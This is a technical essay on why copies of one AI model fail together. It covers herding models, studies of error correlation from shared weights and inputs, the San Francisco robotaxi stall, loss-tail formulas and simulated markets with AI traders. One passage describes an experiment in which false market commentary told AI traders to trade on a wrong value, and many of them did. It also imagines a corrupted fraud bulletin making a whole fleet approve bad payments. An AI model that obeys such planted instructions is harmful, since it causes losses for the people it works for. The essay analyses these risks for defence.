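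The best evidence is that β no longer fell with the length of the list when Itkin added the totals for each side to GPT-4o's prompt. But the added sentence also made the totals more prominent, which could have strengthened conformity by itself. In another test, GPT-4o was asked only which opinion was more common, and its answers didn't get worse as the list grew. Itkin counts this as support, but if the model had to answer from the list, it suggests that GPT-4o can identify the majority in a long list when asked to, but doesn't use it when choosing an opinion.

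The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because De Marzo and colleagues had already attributed the limit to how much information a model can process. The size of the limit is less settled. Itkin estimates it at about 900 agents for GPT-4o, more than ten times the figure of 80, and concedes that the method overestimates β in small groups.

A critical size would in any case give little protection. Itkin found that the models recognised a 75% majority at every list length and lost only the ability to detect weak majorities. A large fleet of such agents might never reach agreement from an even split, but one that started in agreement would stay in agreement. Copies of one model that start work on the same day with the same instructions are likely to start in agreement. A log that displays totals would remove the limit.

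### Choosing the model for a fleet

The bank can decide which model applies by measuring the response curve before it fits anything to past errors. It shows test copies scripted logs, in the format and length that the real fleet uses, in which 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the other copies follow. It then plots how often a test copy follows against the share shown in the log and compares the curve with the diagonal, where the two are equal.

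- **The curve crosses the diagonal once, with a slope s clearly below 1.** The fleet has one stable mix and fluctuates around it like N(1 − s) independent copies. With a slope of 0.5, 100,000 copies behave like 50,000 independent ones. A bell curve is good enough for the effect of copying, and the bank should look for common causes instead.
- **The curve is a straight line with a slope just below 1.** Kirman's model applies, and ε is 1 minus the slope. If the square-root loss rule also holds, the tail index is about 2Nq, where q is the chance that a copy checks although the log shows all others following. If the index is in the single digits, the 3/2 model is worth using. If it is in the hundreds, a bell curve will do.
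- **The curve crosses the diagonal three times.** The fleet has two stable states, and the 3/2 model doesn't apply. The middle crossing is the tipping point. The bank should measure how far the fleet's usual mix is from it and estimate how often an update, an attack or a new type of fraud could push the fleet that far.

The right value of N depends on which copies influence which others. N is the size of the whole fleet if copies look at random others, the number of leaders if the other copies only imitate the leaders, and the number of visible verdicts if every copy reads the same short log.

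The range in which the 3/2 model applies narrows as N grows. In the running example, q is 0.19%, and measuring it to within 10% takes about 52,000 test decisions. A fleet of 100,000 copies would need a q of 0.002% to have the same tail index of 4, and measuring q that precisely would take about five million decisions. The slope would have to be within 0.0004 of 1, and even a tiny bend in the response could create a second stable state. A very large fleet is therefore more likely to have nearly normal fluctuations or two stable states than the power-law bursts of the 3/2 model, unless a bottleneck keeps N small.

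## Separating copying from shared weights and shared inputs

Correlation from copying tends to fade as a fleet grows, but correlation from shared weights or shared inputs doesn't. A bank that finds correlated errors in its fleet therefore needs to know their cause before it applies a formula based on recruitment.

### How copies fail together without influence

Suppose, with invented rates, that 2% of payments are hard, and that each copy gets half of the hard ones wrong and all the others right. Each copy then errs on 1% of payments. If two copies judge the same payment without seeing each other's verdict, both are wrong 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times as often as if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is 0.49. Among the hard payments, however, the copies' errors are independent.

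Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies a general formula for this, which follows a model of software failures by Eckhardt and Lee. If b(x) and t(x) are the chances that two systems fail on case x, then

P(both fail) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

For two copies of one model, the difficulty functions b and t are the same, so their covariance is the variance of difficulty across cases. This variance is positive unless all cases are equally hard.

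The formula assumes both systems get the same case. If two copies have only a 5% chance of getting the same payment and otherwise get unrelated ones, the correlation falls to 5% of 0.49, or about 0.025. Herding produces almost exactly the same correlation in the running example.

The two kinds of correlation respond differently to fleet size. If the bank expands from 1,000 to 100,000 copies and each copy imitates others as often as before, the correlation from herding falls from 0.024 to 0.00025. A new fraud pattern that reaches the whole fleet at once, as in the earlier example, causes a correlation of 0.024 at either size, so the expansion lowers the spread of the failing share only from 1.58 to 1.55 percentage points.

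### Measurements on copies that don't communicate

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured the effect on estimation problems, such as how much coffee conference visitors drink. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions, before any communication between agents, and measured each error in powers of ten.

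After they subtracted the average error on each question in each run, the errors of two copies had a correlation between −0.010 and 0.032, so the copies were practically independent. Across questions, however, the correlation was 0.906, because all copies of a model tended to misjudge the same questions in the same direction. The number of independent agents that would average out as well as N correlated ones is

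N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ),

which gives 1.1 for 30 copies. Averaging the answers of 30 copies reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%. The models were small and did not use extended reasoning, but the result doesn't seem peculiar to these questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 between repeated samples from one model.

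More capable models make fewer errors, but their copies share a larger fraction of the errors that remain. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had models read transcripts of the card game Hanabi and infer which signalling convention each player used. Where the transcript contained evidence, GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time and Opus 5.5 11%. The chance that three copies were all wrong fell from 16% for GPT-5.4-mini to 9% for Opus 5.5, whereas with independent errors it would have fallen from 3.4% to 0.15%. When one copy of Opus 5.5 was wrong, three others were all wrong too 78% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4-mini.

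The better model still had fewer joint failures. But a bank that measures the accuracy of one copy and assumes that copies fail independently will overestimate the protection that extra copies give, by a factor of about 5 for GPT-5.4-mini and 60 for Opus 5.5. Even at maximum effort, when Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens per answer, three copies were still worth only 1.1 independent ones.

### The risk floor and its sources

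In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Jillian Ross and colleagues derive the limit for agents that act on a shared system, such as traders who move a price. They split each agent's action into two parts. The corrective part is proportional to the gap between the true value and the current price, so it pushes the price towards the true value. The rest of the action, r, contains everything else that affects the agent's decision. If r has variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ, its average over N agents has the variance

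(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

This is the earlier formula for the failing share of payments, with p(1 − p) replaced by σ². The term (1 − ρ)σ²/N is the diversifiable part, and ρσ² remains however many agents there are.

Ross and colleagues then divide r into three uncorrelated components:

- a model-family component with variance σ_a², which agents of one family share because of their architecture and training
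- a shared-environment component with variance σ_p², which affects all agents whatever their family
- an individual component with variance σ_ξ².

Two agents from the same family have the correlation (σ_a² + σ_p²)/σ², and two agents from different families have the correlation σ_p²/σ². For a population split equally among F families, it follows that the variance of the average is

σ_p² + σ_a²/F + σ_ξ²/N.

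Suppose the variance is 30 from shared weights, 20 from the shared environment and 50 from differences between individual copies (invented figures). A large fleet of one model has a variance floor of 50. Using five model families lowers the floor to 26, and adding more families can't bring it below 20. In the market simulations, most of the shared-environment component arose because all traders started with the same portfolio, so they ran out of cash or stock at about the same time.

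The correlation can rise without raising the floor. If the individual variance in this example fell from 50 to 25, the correlation within a family would rise from 0.50 to 0.67, but the floor would stay at 50. More capable models may be more correlated simply because they behave less erratically, so a higher correlation alone doesn't show that they are riskier.

### Seven models and 64 trading scenarios

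To measure the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in the price gap, recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers from each model to each scenario, subtracted a straight-line fit to the price gap, and correlated what remained for all 21 pairs of models.

Pairs with higher average capability had more strongly correlated remainders. Capability and shared provider together explained 47% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by users' votes in Chatbot Arena, and 58% when it was measured by the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference (p = 0.39 and 0.28). The floor on the variance of an average was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. By the formula, an average over eight models would have a variance of about 0.011, so adding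 more models would barely reduce it.

The evidence on capability is weaker than its p-values of 0.001 or less imply, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and so are not independent. The finding on providers is weaker still, because the listed models come from four companies with two models each, so only three of the 21 pairs can have shared a provider. The remainders also include sensible behaviour, since two models that both react to the same analyst's report count as correlated even if both are right to do so.

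### Simulated markets with true and false information

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. In each run, AI traders that all used the same model replaced some or all of the traders who acted at random. The researchers measured the average distance between the price and the true value.

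With accurate information, the error fell steadily for all three models as the share of AI traders rose. When all traders were AI agents, the remaining error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The ranking matched how strongly each model traded on a price gap. Each condition had five runs.

In a second experiment, every agent received eight pieces of market commentary in every round, either mixed and harmless or all false. In the false version, agents read in all eight pieces that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and that they should trade on a lower estimate. With this false commentary, the error rose with the share of AI traders and reached five to seven times the level in a market of random traders. Every AI order pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was harmless, but when it was false, only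 68% of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash did, 54% from Haiku and 42% from Sonnet.

The effect is large, but the exact multiple is uncertain because this experiment had only three runs per condition. It also partly tests obedience, because the commentary contained an instruction. The experiments varied the share of AI traders rather than their number, so they don't test the prediction that the floor stays the same as a population grows. For the payment fleet, the closest equivalent would be a corrupted fraud bulletin in every copy's prompt, which could make all copies approve the same bad payments even if no copy saw another's verdict.

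### Errors shared by different models

If different models made independent mistakes, the bank could get below the floor by mixing them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether mistakes are independent, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On Helm, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On HuggingFace, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

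Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even across companies and architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure of agreement that corrects for chance.

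Kim and colleagues studied hundreds of models, so they could detect an effect of the company that Ross and colleagues could easily have missed with seven. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images and found an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. The 17 models together were worth fewer than three independent ones. So changing the provider helps a little, but most of the correlation remains.

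Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of the gap would remain even if the judges were perfect, because they would agree that certain applicants don't fit the job.

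Shared difficulty causes part of the agreement in all these studies. Beaumaster and Schrater separated it from model-specific blind spots with a statistical model that gives each player's convention a difficulty and each AI model an accuracy. Difficulty alone predicted most of the joint errors. All three copies of Opus 5.5 were wrong together 1.66 times as often as difficulty predicted, but a team of different models had no excess joint errors. Mixing models therefore removed the joint errors due to model-specific blind spots but not those due to shared difficulty.

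### Which kind of diversity predicts independent failure

Two models can write very different answers and still fail on the same questions. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared two ways to measure how much models differ. They collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts.

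One measure compared the meaning of the responses. The other used a compression program, which shrinks a file by finding repeated patterns. Two responses that compress much better together than separately share patterns in the order of their characters. Tieman and Markou also compressed scrambled versions of the responses to remove the part of the result that character frequencies alone explained. They call what remains generative-process diversity, since it should reflect how a model produces text as well as what the text means.

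They then checked how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks, beyond what chance and especially tempting wrong answers would explain. Pairs with more generative-process diversity shared fewer failures, with a rank correlation of −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for capability and differences in meaning. Excess agreement on wrong answers fell by about half, from 0.167 in the least diverse pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse. Differences in meaning had no clear relation to shared failure when only capability was held fixed.

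The estimate was negative on all ten benchmarks, but it was clearly different from zero on only four. The study is observational, so it doesn't show that a team assembled by this measure would fail less often. But it suggests that different-looking explanations aren't a good reason for a bank to choose a second model.

Retraining the same model reduces error correlation less than using a different model does. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two AI judges trained from one base model with different random seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

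### The robotaxis that stopped in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis, which all run the same driving system, stopped in traffic. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a taxi treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests for confirmation came at once that a backlog formed, and some taxis blocked the road while they waited.

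News reports support this explanation and add figures that the company at first withheld. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March 2026 that Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages. Just over 800 taxis had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that each stoppage lasted at least two minutes. The county transport authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 taxis stalled, but it appears to have confused stoppages with vehicles. It also reports that people had to retrieve taxis manually in at least 63 cases and that one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

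The taxis apparently didn't copy one another. They met the same unusual input at the same time and, because they ran the same software, responded with the same request. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the vehicles' software, because Waymo couldn't help so many taxis at once.

The taxis did affect one another in other ways, by sharing a queue for help and, in some cases, physically blocking others, as the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The queue explains why the trouble grew so suddenly. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants. If all were on duty and each request took one minute (an invented figure), they could handle 70 requests a minute. At 60 requests a minute, most taxis would get an answer almost at once. At 80, the queue would grow by ten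 taxis a minute, and after half an hour a newly stopped taxi would wait more than four minutes.

Testing one taxi at one dark traffic light, with an assistant free to answer, would probably have revealed no problem. Waymo says its procedure had worked in smaller outages. Kirman's model would not have predicted the event either, because no taxi recruited another to its own behaviour. Waymo has since enabled its taxis to receive information about outages, so they need to contact assistants less often. This removes one common cause of failure, but others remain. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several taxis got stuck on flooded streets, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

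### A test that separates the causes

The bank can separate these causes by experiment. It runs test copies that work like the real fleet, measures the correlation between their errors, and then makes three changes.

1. **Hide the other copies' outputs.** If the correlation falls, copying caused the difference. The independent world in the music experiment by Hashemi and colleagues serves the same purpose.
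2. **Vary the inputs, with outputs still hidden.** Each copy gets different payments, and then also different background documents. If the correlation falls, the copies were failing together because they faced the same material.
3. **Restore the shared inputs and vary the models, with outputs still hidden.** If the correlation falls, shared weights caused the difference. What remains comes from difficulty that all the models share, from overlapping training data or from errors in the answer key.

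The bank has to restore the shared inputs before it varies the models, because even identical copies fail independently when they judge unrelated payments. The reductions from steps 2 and 3 therefore overlap and don't add up to the total.

The results of Fortuna and Bertalanič show what the measurements might look like.

| Condition | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Agents see each other's answers for two further rounds | Disagreement falls by 93%, but the shared error per question changes by only −0.9% | Copying creates agreement and barely affects the shared error |
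| Outputs hidden, same model, same questions | Correlation of 0.906 | Copies fail together without any influence |
| Outputs hidden, different models, same questions | Correlation of 0.591 | About a third of the correlation is specific to the model |
| Outputs hidden, average error on each question removed | Correlation between −0.010 and 0.032 | Almost nothing is left once the question is accounted for |

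The agents' errors were already correlated before they saw each other's answers, and talking only made them look more certain. Someone who watched only the disagreement would wrongly conclude that copying was the main problem.

Hiding outputs can change more than the influence between copies. In the payment fleet, a copy without a log can't follow earlier verdicts, so every copy would have to check, and the average error rate would change. A better test gives each copy a log from a different, separately run fleet, so it can still follow verdicts but no two copies follow the same ones. The bank should also start with new copies, because existing ones may stay in similar states for weeks after it separates their logs.

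An experiment in which agents revise their answers also needs a control group whose agents see only their own earlier answers. When Fortuna and Bertalanič included such a group, its errors fell at least as much as those of agents who saw their peers' answers, so the small improvement came from revising and not from communication.

The effect of the prompt should be compared separately, because all copies share it. When Beaumaster and Schrater's models had no evidence about a player, most copies picked the convention that the prompt listed first. Giving half the copies swapped labels removed this shared default, though their teams still did worse than teams with independent errors would have. Ghanem lists other things that systems can share, including training data, search tools and the written specification. If the specification is wrong, even independent copies will all make the same mistake.

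Beaumaster and Schrater analysed a natural version of the test in 6,608 human forecasters, some of whom had received the same randomly assigned training. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. Forecasters on the same team, who could see each other's predictions, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as forecasters on different teams. A shared channel therefore mattered more than shared training in this group, although forecasters may not have been assigned to teams at random. Copies of an AI model have far more in common than one training course, so the bank can't expect the same result from them.

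Rare shared causes are hard to find in ordinary data. If a new fraud pattern reaches the whole fleet once in 1,000 rounds, 10,000 rounds contain only about ten cases, and the estimated correlation has an error of roughly a third. The bank can learn faster by deliberately including difficult cases, but it then has to estimate separately how often they occur in real work.

### Whether a common-factor model is enough

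An analyst might reasonably skip the herding model and use a static common-factor model, which is standard in credit risk. In each round, a copy fails if the sum of a random factor shared by the whole fleet and the copy's own random draw is below a threshold. The only inputs are the average failure rate and the correlation, and the model works whatever caused the correlation. Herding can be treated as one more source of the common factor, as Nagaraj and Lee's model treats deference between agents.

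But even a static model has to specify the shape of the factor's distribution. The table compares two factors that give 1,000 copies the same average failure rate and pairwise correlation. One follows a bell curve, and the other is the new fraud pattern, which reaches the whole fleet once in 1,000 rounds.

| | Bell-curve factor | Rare fraud pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 1% | 1% |
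| Pairwise correlation | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Rounds with 50 or more failures | About 3% | 0.1% |
| Rounds with 450 or more failures | About 1 in 2.5 million | 1 in 1,000 |

If the rare fraud pattern is the true cause, the bell curve predicts far too many moderately bad rounds and far too few disastrous ones.

A static model's other weakness is that it draws the factor afresh in each round, so bad rounds don't cluster. It can still match the herding model's long-run distribution exactly if the analyst draws each day's variance from the same inverse-gamma distribution. The chance of an error beyond five standard deviations is then 0.21%, as in the running example. But it stays at 0.21% on the day after such an error, whereas in the herding model it rises to 8.4%. The static model is therefore enough for estimating the average number of bad days in ten years, but not for deciding whether to keep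 the fleet running tomorrow or how large a reserve is needed to survive a bad month.

Letting the factor change slowly restores the clusters. The San Francisco power cut lasted for hours, so a taxi that met an unlit traffic light at six o'clock was likely to meet another at seven. Ross and colleagues note that their floor understates the long-run variance if the agents' shared errors persist from one round to the next. For similar reasons, Nagaraj and Lee replace their static model with a continuous-time one, and recover the static version as the limit for rare events. A static model is therefore most defensible when joint failures are rare and short.

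| | Common factor drawn afresh each round | Common factor that changes slowly | Herding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large errors cluster | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separating the logs lowers the correlation | No | No | Yes |
| The correlation falls as the fleet grows | No | No | Yes, if each copy imitates as often as before |
| Source of the parameters | Past errors | A long record of past errors | Measured switching rates |

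A slowly changing factor can reproduce the 3/2 model without any copying. If the difficulty of the payment stream made the variance of the errors follow the 3/2 equation, the errors would have the same tail index and the same clusters as in the running example. The tail formulas would still be correct, but the ratio a2/b would no longer describe how copies affect one another. The bank would have to estimate that ratio from past errors, and neither removing the log nor adding copies would make the tail thinner.

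## Translating agent behaviour into losses

The herding rule predicts how many copies check and how many follow, but the bank's possible loss also depends on the loss rule. If the loss were proportional to the number of followers, the worst possible day in the running example, with 1,000 followers instead of the usual 950, would produce a loss only about 5% larger than the average day's. The loss distribution has a fat tail only if the loss keeps growing as checkers become rare.

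### The loss-rule formula

Suppose the loss is

L = k × u^(−κ),

where u is the magnified share of checkers (38 times their share in the running example), k is a fixed amount of money, and κ measures how steeply the loss rises as checkers disappear. The loss exceeds a large amount x when u is below (k/x)^(1/κ). Since u has a gamma distribution, the chance that it is below a small number ε is proportional to ε^(a2/b). The chance of a loss above x is therefore proportional to x^(−(a2/b)/κ), so

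tail index = (a2/b)/κ.

The thickness of the tail depends on a ratio, with the numerator set by the herding rates and the denominator by the loss rule. Doubling κ has the same effect on the tail as halving a2/b, so an error in the loss rule is as serious as an error in the switching rates.

The formula extends a known result. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* shows that y^(−γ) has a power-law tail with index 1/γ whenever y can pass through zero. This corresponds to a2/b = 1 here. *Mechanism for Powerlaws without Self-Organization* adds that the exponent changes if the density of y vanishes or diverges as a power law near zero, as the density of u does for other values of a2/b. It also warns against taking such tails as evidence of collective organisation. Anything besides herding that often brings the number of checkers close to zero could also produce a power law in the bank's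 losses.

The size of a loss also depends on chance, for example through the amount of the payment involved. Such a random factor leaves the tail index of the losses unchanged if its own tail is thinner, but if its tail is fatter, the losses take the factor's index. If payment amounts had a fatter tail, with an index of 1.5, the losses would also have an index of 1.5, however the copies behaved.

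### How long an error survives

In this illustration with invented figures, a wrong entry gets into the log, and followers rely on it until a checking copy finds it. Each checker would take 50 hours on average to find the entry alone. With 50 checkers the error lasts about an hour, and with five about ten hours, so its lifetime is proportional to 1/u.

The value of κ depends on how the damage adds up over the entry's lifetime. If the entry is an outdated exchange rate, the bank might overpay in some hours and underpay in others, by about $1,000 an hour. The net error then grows like a random walk, as the square root of the lifetime, which gives κ = 1/2 and a tail index of 4. If the entry instead lists a fraudster as cleared, and the fraudster takes $1,000 every hour, the loss grows in proportion to the lifetime, which gives κ = 1 and a tail index of 2.

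| Copies checking | Average lifetime of the error | Typical net error, random walk | Typical loss, steady theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 hour | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 10 | 5 hours | $2,200 | $5,000 |
| 5 | 10 hours | $3,200 | $10,000 |
| 1 | 50 hours | $7,100 | $50,000 |

Far enough into the tail, a loss ten times as large is 10,000 times rarer if the tail index is 4, but only 100 times rarer if it is 2. At an index of 2 the variance is infinite, so a reserve cannot be set at five standard deviations.

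Damage can also accelerate. If the fraudster brings in accomplices at a steady rate, the loss grows as the square of the lifetime. Then κ is 2 and the index is 1, so even the average loss is infinite. A real bank's average loss must be finite, so the power law must stop holding above some size of loss.

### Where the power law stops

The size of the fleet is one limit on the range of losses a power law could cover. If the loss is the number of copies that fail in a round, that range is at most a factor of 100, from the average of 10 in the payment example to all 1,000.

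Spontaneous switching keeps adding checkers to the fleet, which limits how long errors last. A calculation that counts whole copies and lets them keep switching gives an error a 3.0% chance of lasting more than 10 hours, a 0.27% chance of lasting more than 50 and a 0.02% chance of lasting more than 200. Over this range, the chances stay within a factor of three of a power law with index 2. Between 200 and 800 hours, the power law would fall 16-fold, but the calculated chance falls about 8,000-fold.

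If outside auditors who don't use the log review every entry after 24 hours, no error lasts longer than that. About 0.8% of errors would last until the audit, and steady theft would cost $24,000 in each of those cases, rather than $24,000 or more.

Finally, losses can't exceed the total at stake, so a fraudster can drain at most $50,000 from a $50,000 account. The table shows the range over which losses would still approximately follow a power law if each limit acted alone.

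| Limit | Range, random walk | Range, steady theft |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of the fleet | $3,200 to $14,000 | $10,000 to $200,000 |
| Audit after 24 hours | $3,200 to $4,900 | $10,000 to $24,000 |
| $50,000 in the account | Not reached before the fleet recovers | $10,000 to $50,000 |

In the random-walk case, the power law holds over a range of losses spanning at most a factor of five, which is too narrow for an analyst to recognise it in the data. The formula is more useful for steady theft, where the range can reach a factor of 20. The bank can use the power law for losses below the limit and should assign the remaining probability to the limit itself, which also makes the average and variance finite.

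Financial markets have limits of this kind, but they may not cover a whole fleet. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI traders, notes that position limits stop a single agent from taking excessive risks. But a thousand copies that each stay within their limit can still hold a very large position together. AI trading software may also lack such limits altogether. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) rated academic designs and found that none implemented the controls that market rules require.

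### Finding κ from data

The bank can't estimate κ from past losses alone, because the tail index depends only on the ratio of a2/b to κ. A fleet with a2/b = 2 and κ = 1/2 has the same index, 4, as one with a2/b = 4 and κ = 1. The bank therefore has to record when each error began, when a copy found it, how many copies were checking in between, and how much the error cost.

If the bank plots the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the number of checkers, the slope is −κ. The points scatter widely by chance, since the same number of checkers may find one error in minutes and another in days. In the illustration, about 160 errors would be enough to separate κ = 1/2 from κ = 1 by four standard errors, provided that the number of checkers varied as much as it does in the long run, which is much more than it varies over a few weeks.

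The bank can avoid this problem with a test fleet. It fixes the number of checkers at 50 in some runs and five in others, plants known errors, and compares the typical losses. A tenfold difference means that κ is 1, and a threefold difference means it is about 1/2. Fifty planted errors at each fleet size would distinguish the two values.

Such a test can still mislead if the damage has both a random and a steady part. Suppose the random part is $1,000 an hour and the steady part is $100 an hour. After ten hours, the random part amounts to about $3,200 and the steady part to $1,000, so the loss looks like a random walk. The two are equal after 100 hours, and after that the steady part is larger. A bank that estimated κ from errors lasting a few hours would get about 1/2 and underestimate the losses from the rare errors that last for weeks. It should therefore also check whether the hourly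 losses from one error tend to have the same sign.

### Herding and redemptions by AI investors

Markets with AI traders are the closest setting to Wagner's original model. There the loss rule describes how orders move prices, and Wagner took κ = 1/2 from Zhang's square-root law. Several studies from 2026 measured how AI investors behave together, which is the other half of the problem.

*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* (Song, 2026) studied agents that look up documents before they trade. The agents traded cryptocurrencies on past minute-by-minute data, under the same risk controls and without communicating. As the share of documents they had in common rose from zero to 100%, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41. In a very large fleet, that increase would reduce the effective number of independent agents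 from about 25 to between two and three. The agents' combined positions also became more volatile, while average profits did not systematically improve.

Song calls this herding, but the agents could not see each other's actions, so the correlation comes from a common cause and the ratio a2/b has no meaning for it. The correlation also cannot be used to estimate κ, because it doesn't measure how far the agents' joint orders would move a price.

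Direct evidence on copying comes from *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, in which two Federal Reserve economists, Hansen and Lee (2026), repeated a laboratory experiment previously run with 32 finance professionals in London. An asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each sees the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. In one version, the price reacts so slowly to trades that a trader can sometimes profit by ignoring the signal and following the majority.

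The AI agents ran on four models from 2024 and early 2025. In the slow-price version, they traded on their own signal in 97% of decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. They never followed the crowd, although doing so would have been profitable in 37% of their decisions. Their written explanations suggest this was because most of them worked out the asset's value from the signal alone and ignored the earlier trades. A fleet of these agents would have a b close to zero, and copying would add almost nothing to the tail.

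Changing the prompt removed this protection. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when following was optimal, the agents followed in 47% of decisions, and their expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. A bank that optimised its agents for profit might therefore raise b unintentionally. However, the experiment's instructions were unusually explicit and would be hard to give in a real market, where nobody knows when following is optimal.

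The economists then simulated 1,000 markets with traders who behaved like these profit-seeking agents. After 100 trades, the price was within 0.13 of the true value in three quarters of the markets. In the worst market, a few early wrong signals started a cascade that left the price off by 99.99, almost the largest error possible. The average error never converged to zero, although the median did. These results look more like those of a fleet with two stable states than one with a power-law tail, and someone watching a typical market would see no sign of the bad outcome.

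AI investors can also disagree when they run on the same model. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) simulated a mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who stay. When the fund's prospects are very good or very bad, the right choice is obvious. In between, an investor does best by staying if the others stay and withdrawing if they withdraw.

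The 30 investors ran on DeepSeek's R1 model with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. In the intermediate range, some expected the others to stay, some expected them to leave, and some treated both as equally likely, so only part of the group withdrew. Investors that used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error, all switched at the same point. When the fund could also default, the Q-learners learned to avoid staying so strongly that they withdrew even from funds with strong prospects.

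The disagreement reduced the damage more than in proportion. From the paper's payoff formula, the share that each remaining investor loses to early withdrawals is

0.25 × (number who withdraw)/(number who stay).

If 15 investors withdraw, the others lose 11%, and if all 30 who can withdraw do so, the others lose 37.5%. The ratio of investors who withdraw to those who remain has the same form as the ratio of followers to checkers in the linear law, which corresponds to κ = 1. The 20 investors who can't withdraw provide the cut-off. If all 50 could withdraw, the fund would be empty after 40 had done so, and the other 10 would get nothing.

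Varied beliefs are not a reliable safeguard, though. When each investor received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the fund's prospects, Anand and colleagues found that all 30 reasoned the same way, each assuming that the others would withdraw if their estimates fell below some threshold. In one case 16 withdrew and 14 stayed, but only because their estimates differed. With a shared estimate, they would probably all have made the same choice.

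### Whether fat tails come from the traders or the market

Simulated markets can test the whole chain from behaviour to losses, because they produce a series of returns. In *TwinMarket* (2025), 100 investors running on GPT-4o traded ten stock indexes over five simulated months and discussed them on a forum. The returns had fat tails, and their volatility was highly persistent. The paper attributes both to how it modelled the investors and their environment, which did not involve rule-based techniques.

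Itkin tested this by asking GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model for trading decisions and fitting a simple formula to the answers. The fitted traders followed trends and copied their peers. In a basic market where orders moved the price moderately, excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve, stayed near zero. When the same orders moved the price more strongly, it rose above 7. The traders' behaviour alone therefore did not determine how fat the tails were. The fitted formula is much simpler than the original agents, so some of the fat tails those agents produce might still come from behaviour it leaves out.

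*Bridging Semantics and Utilities* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion about clustering. It compares several kinds of trader in the same simulated Chinese stock market for the first quarter of 2025, and measures clustering by the correlation between the sizes of returns on consecutive days.

| Traders | Correlation between sizes of consecutive returns |
|---|---|
| Prompted AI agents, modelled on the system StockAgent | −0.03 |
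| Prompted AI agents, modelled on TwinMarket | −0.18 |
| AI reads the news, formulas place the orders | 0.25 |
| Formulas only, no AI | 0.40 |
| Real market in the same period | −0.08 |

Clustering appeared only in markets where formulas placed the orders, and it was strongest without any AI. With 57 trading days, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.13, so the two negative values for AI agents are compatible with zero. The formula-based markets also had ten times as many traders. The real market showed no positive clustering in that quarter, so by this measure the prompted agents were closer to it, although Wang and colleagues count positive clustering as a success.

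Rule-based traders can produce extreme tails by themselves. In *KineticSim* (2026), a simulator without language models, excess kurtosis reached 26 once traders who chase recent price moves made up more than 60% of the market. In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models* (2025), the usual statistical patterns of real markets appeared regardless of how many AI-guided traders took part, so the AI traders can't have been the source of those patterns. The AI traders did add a bias linked to how close a price was to its all-time high.

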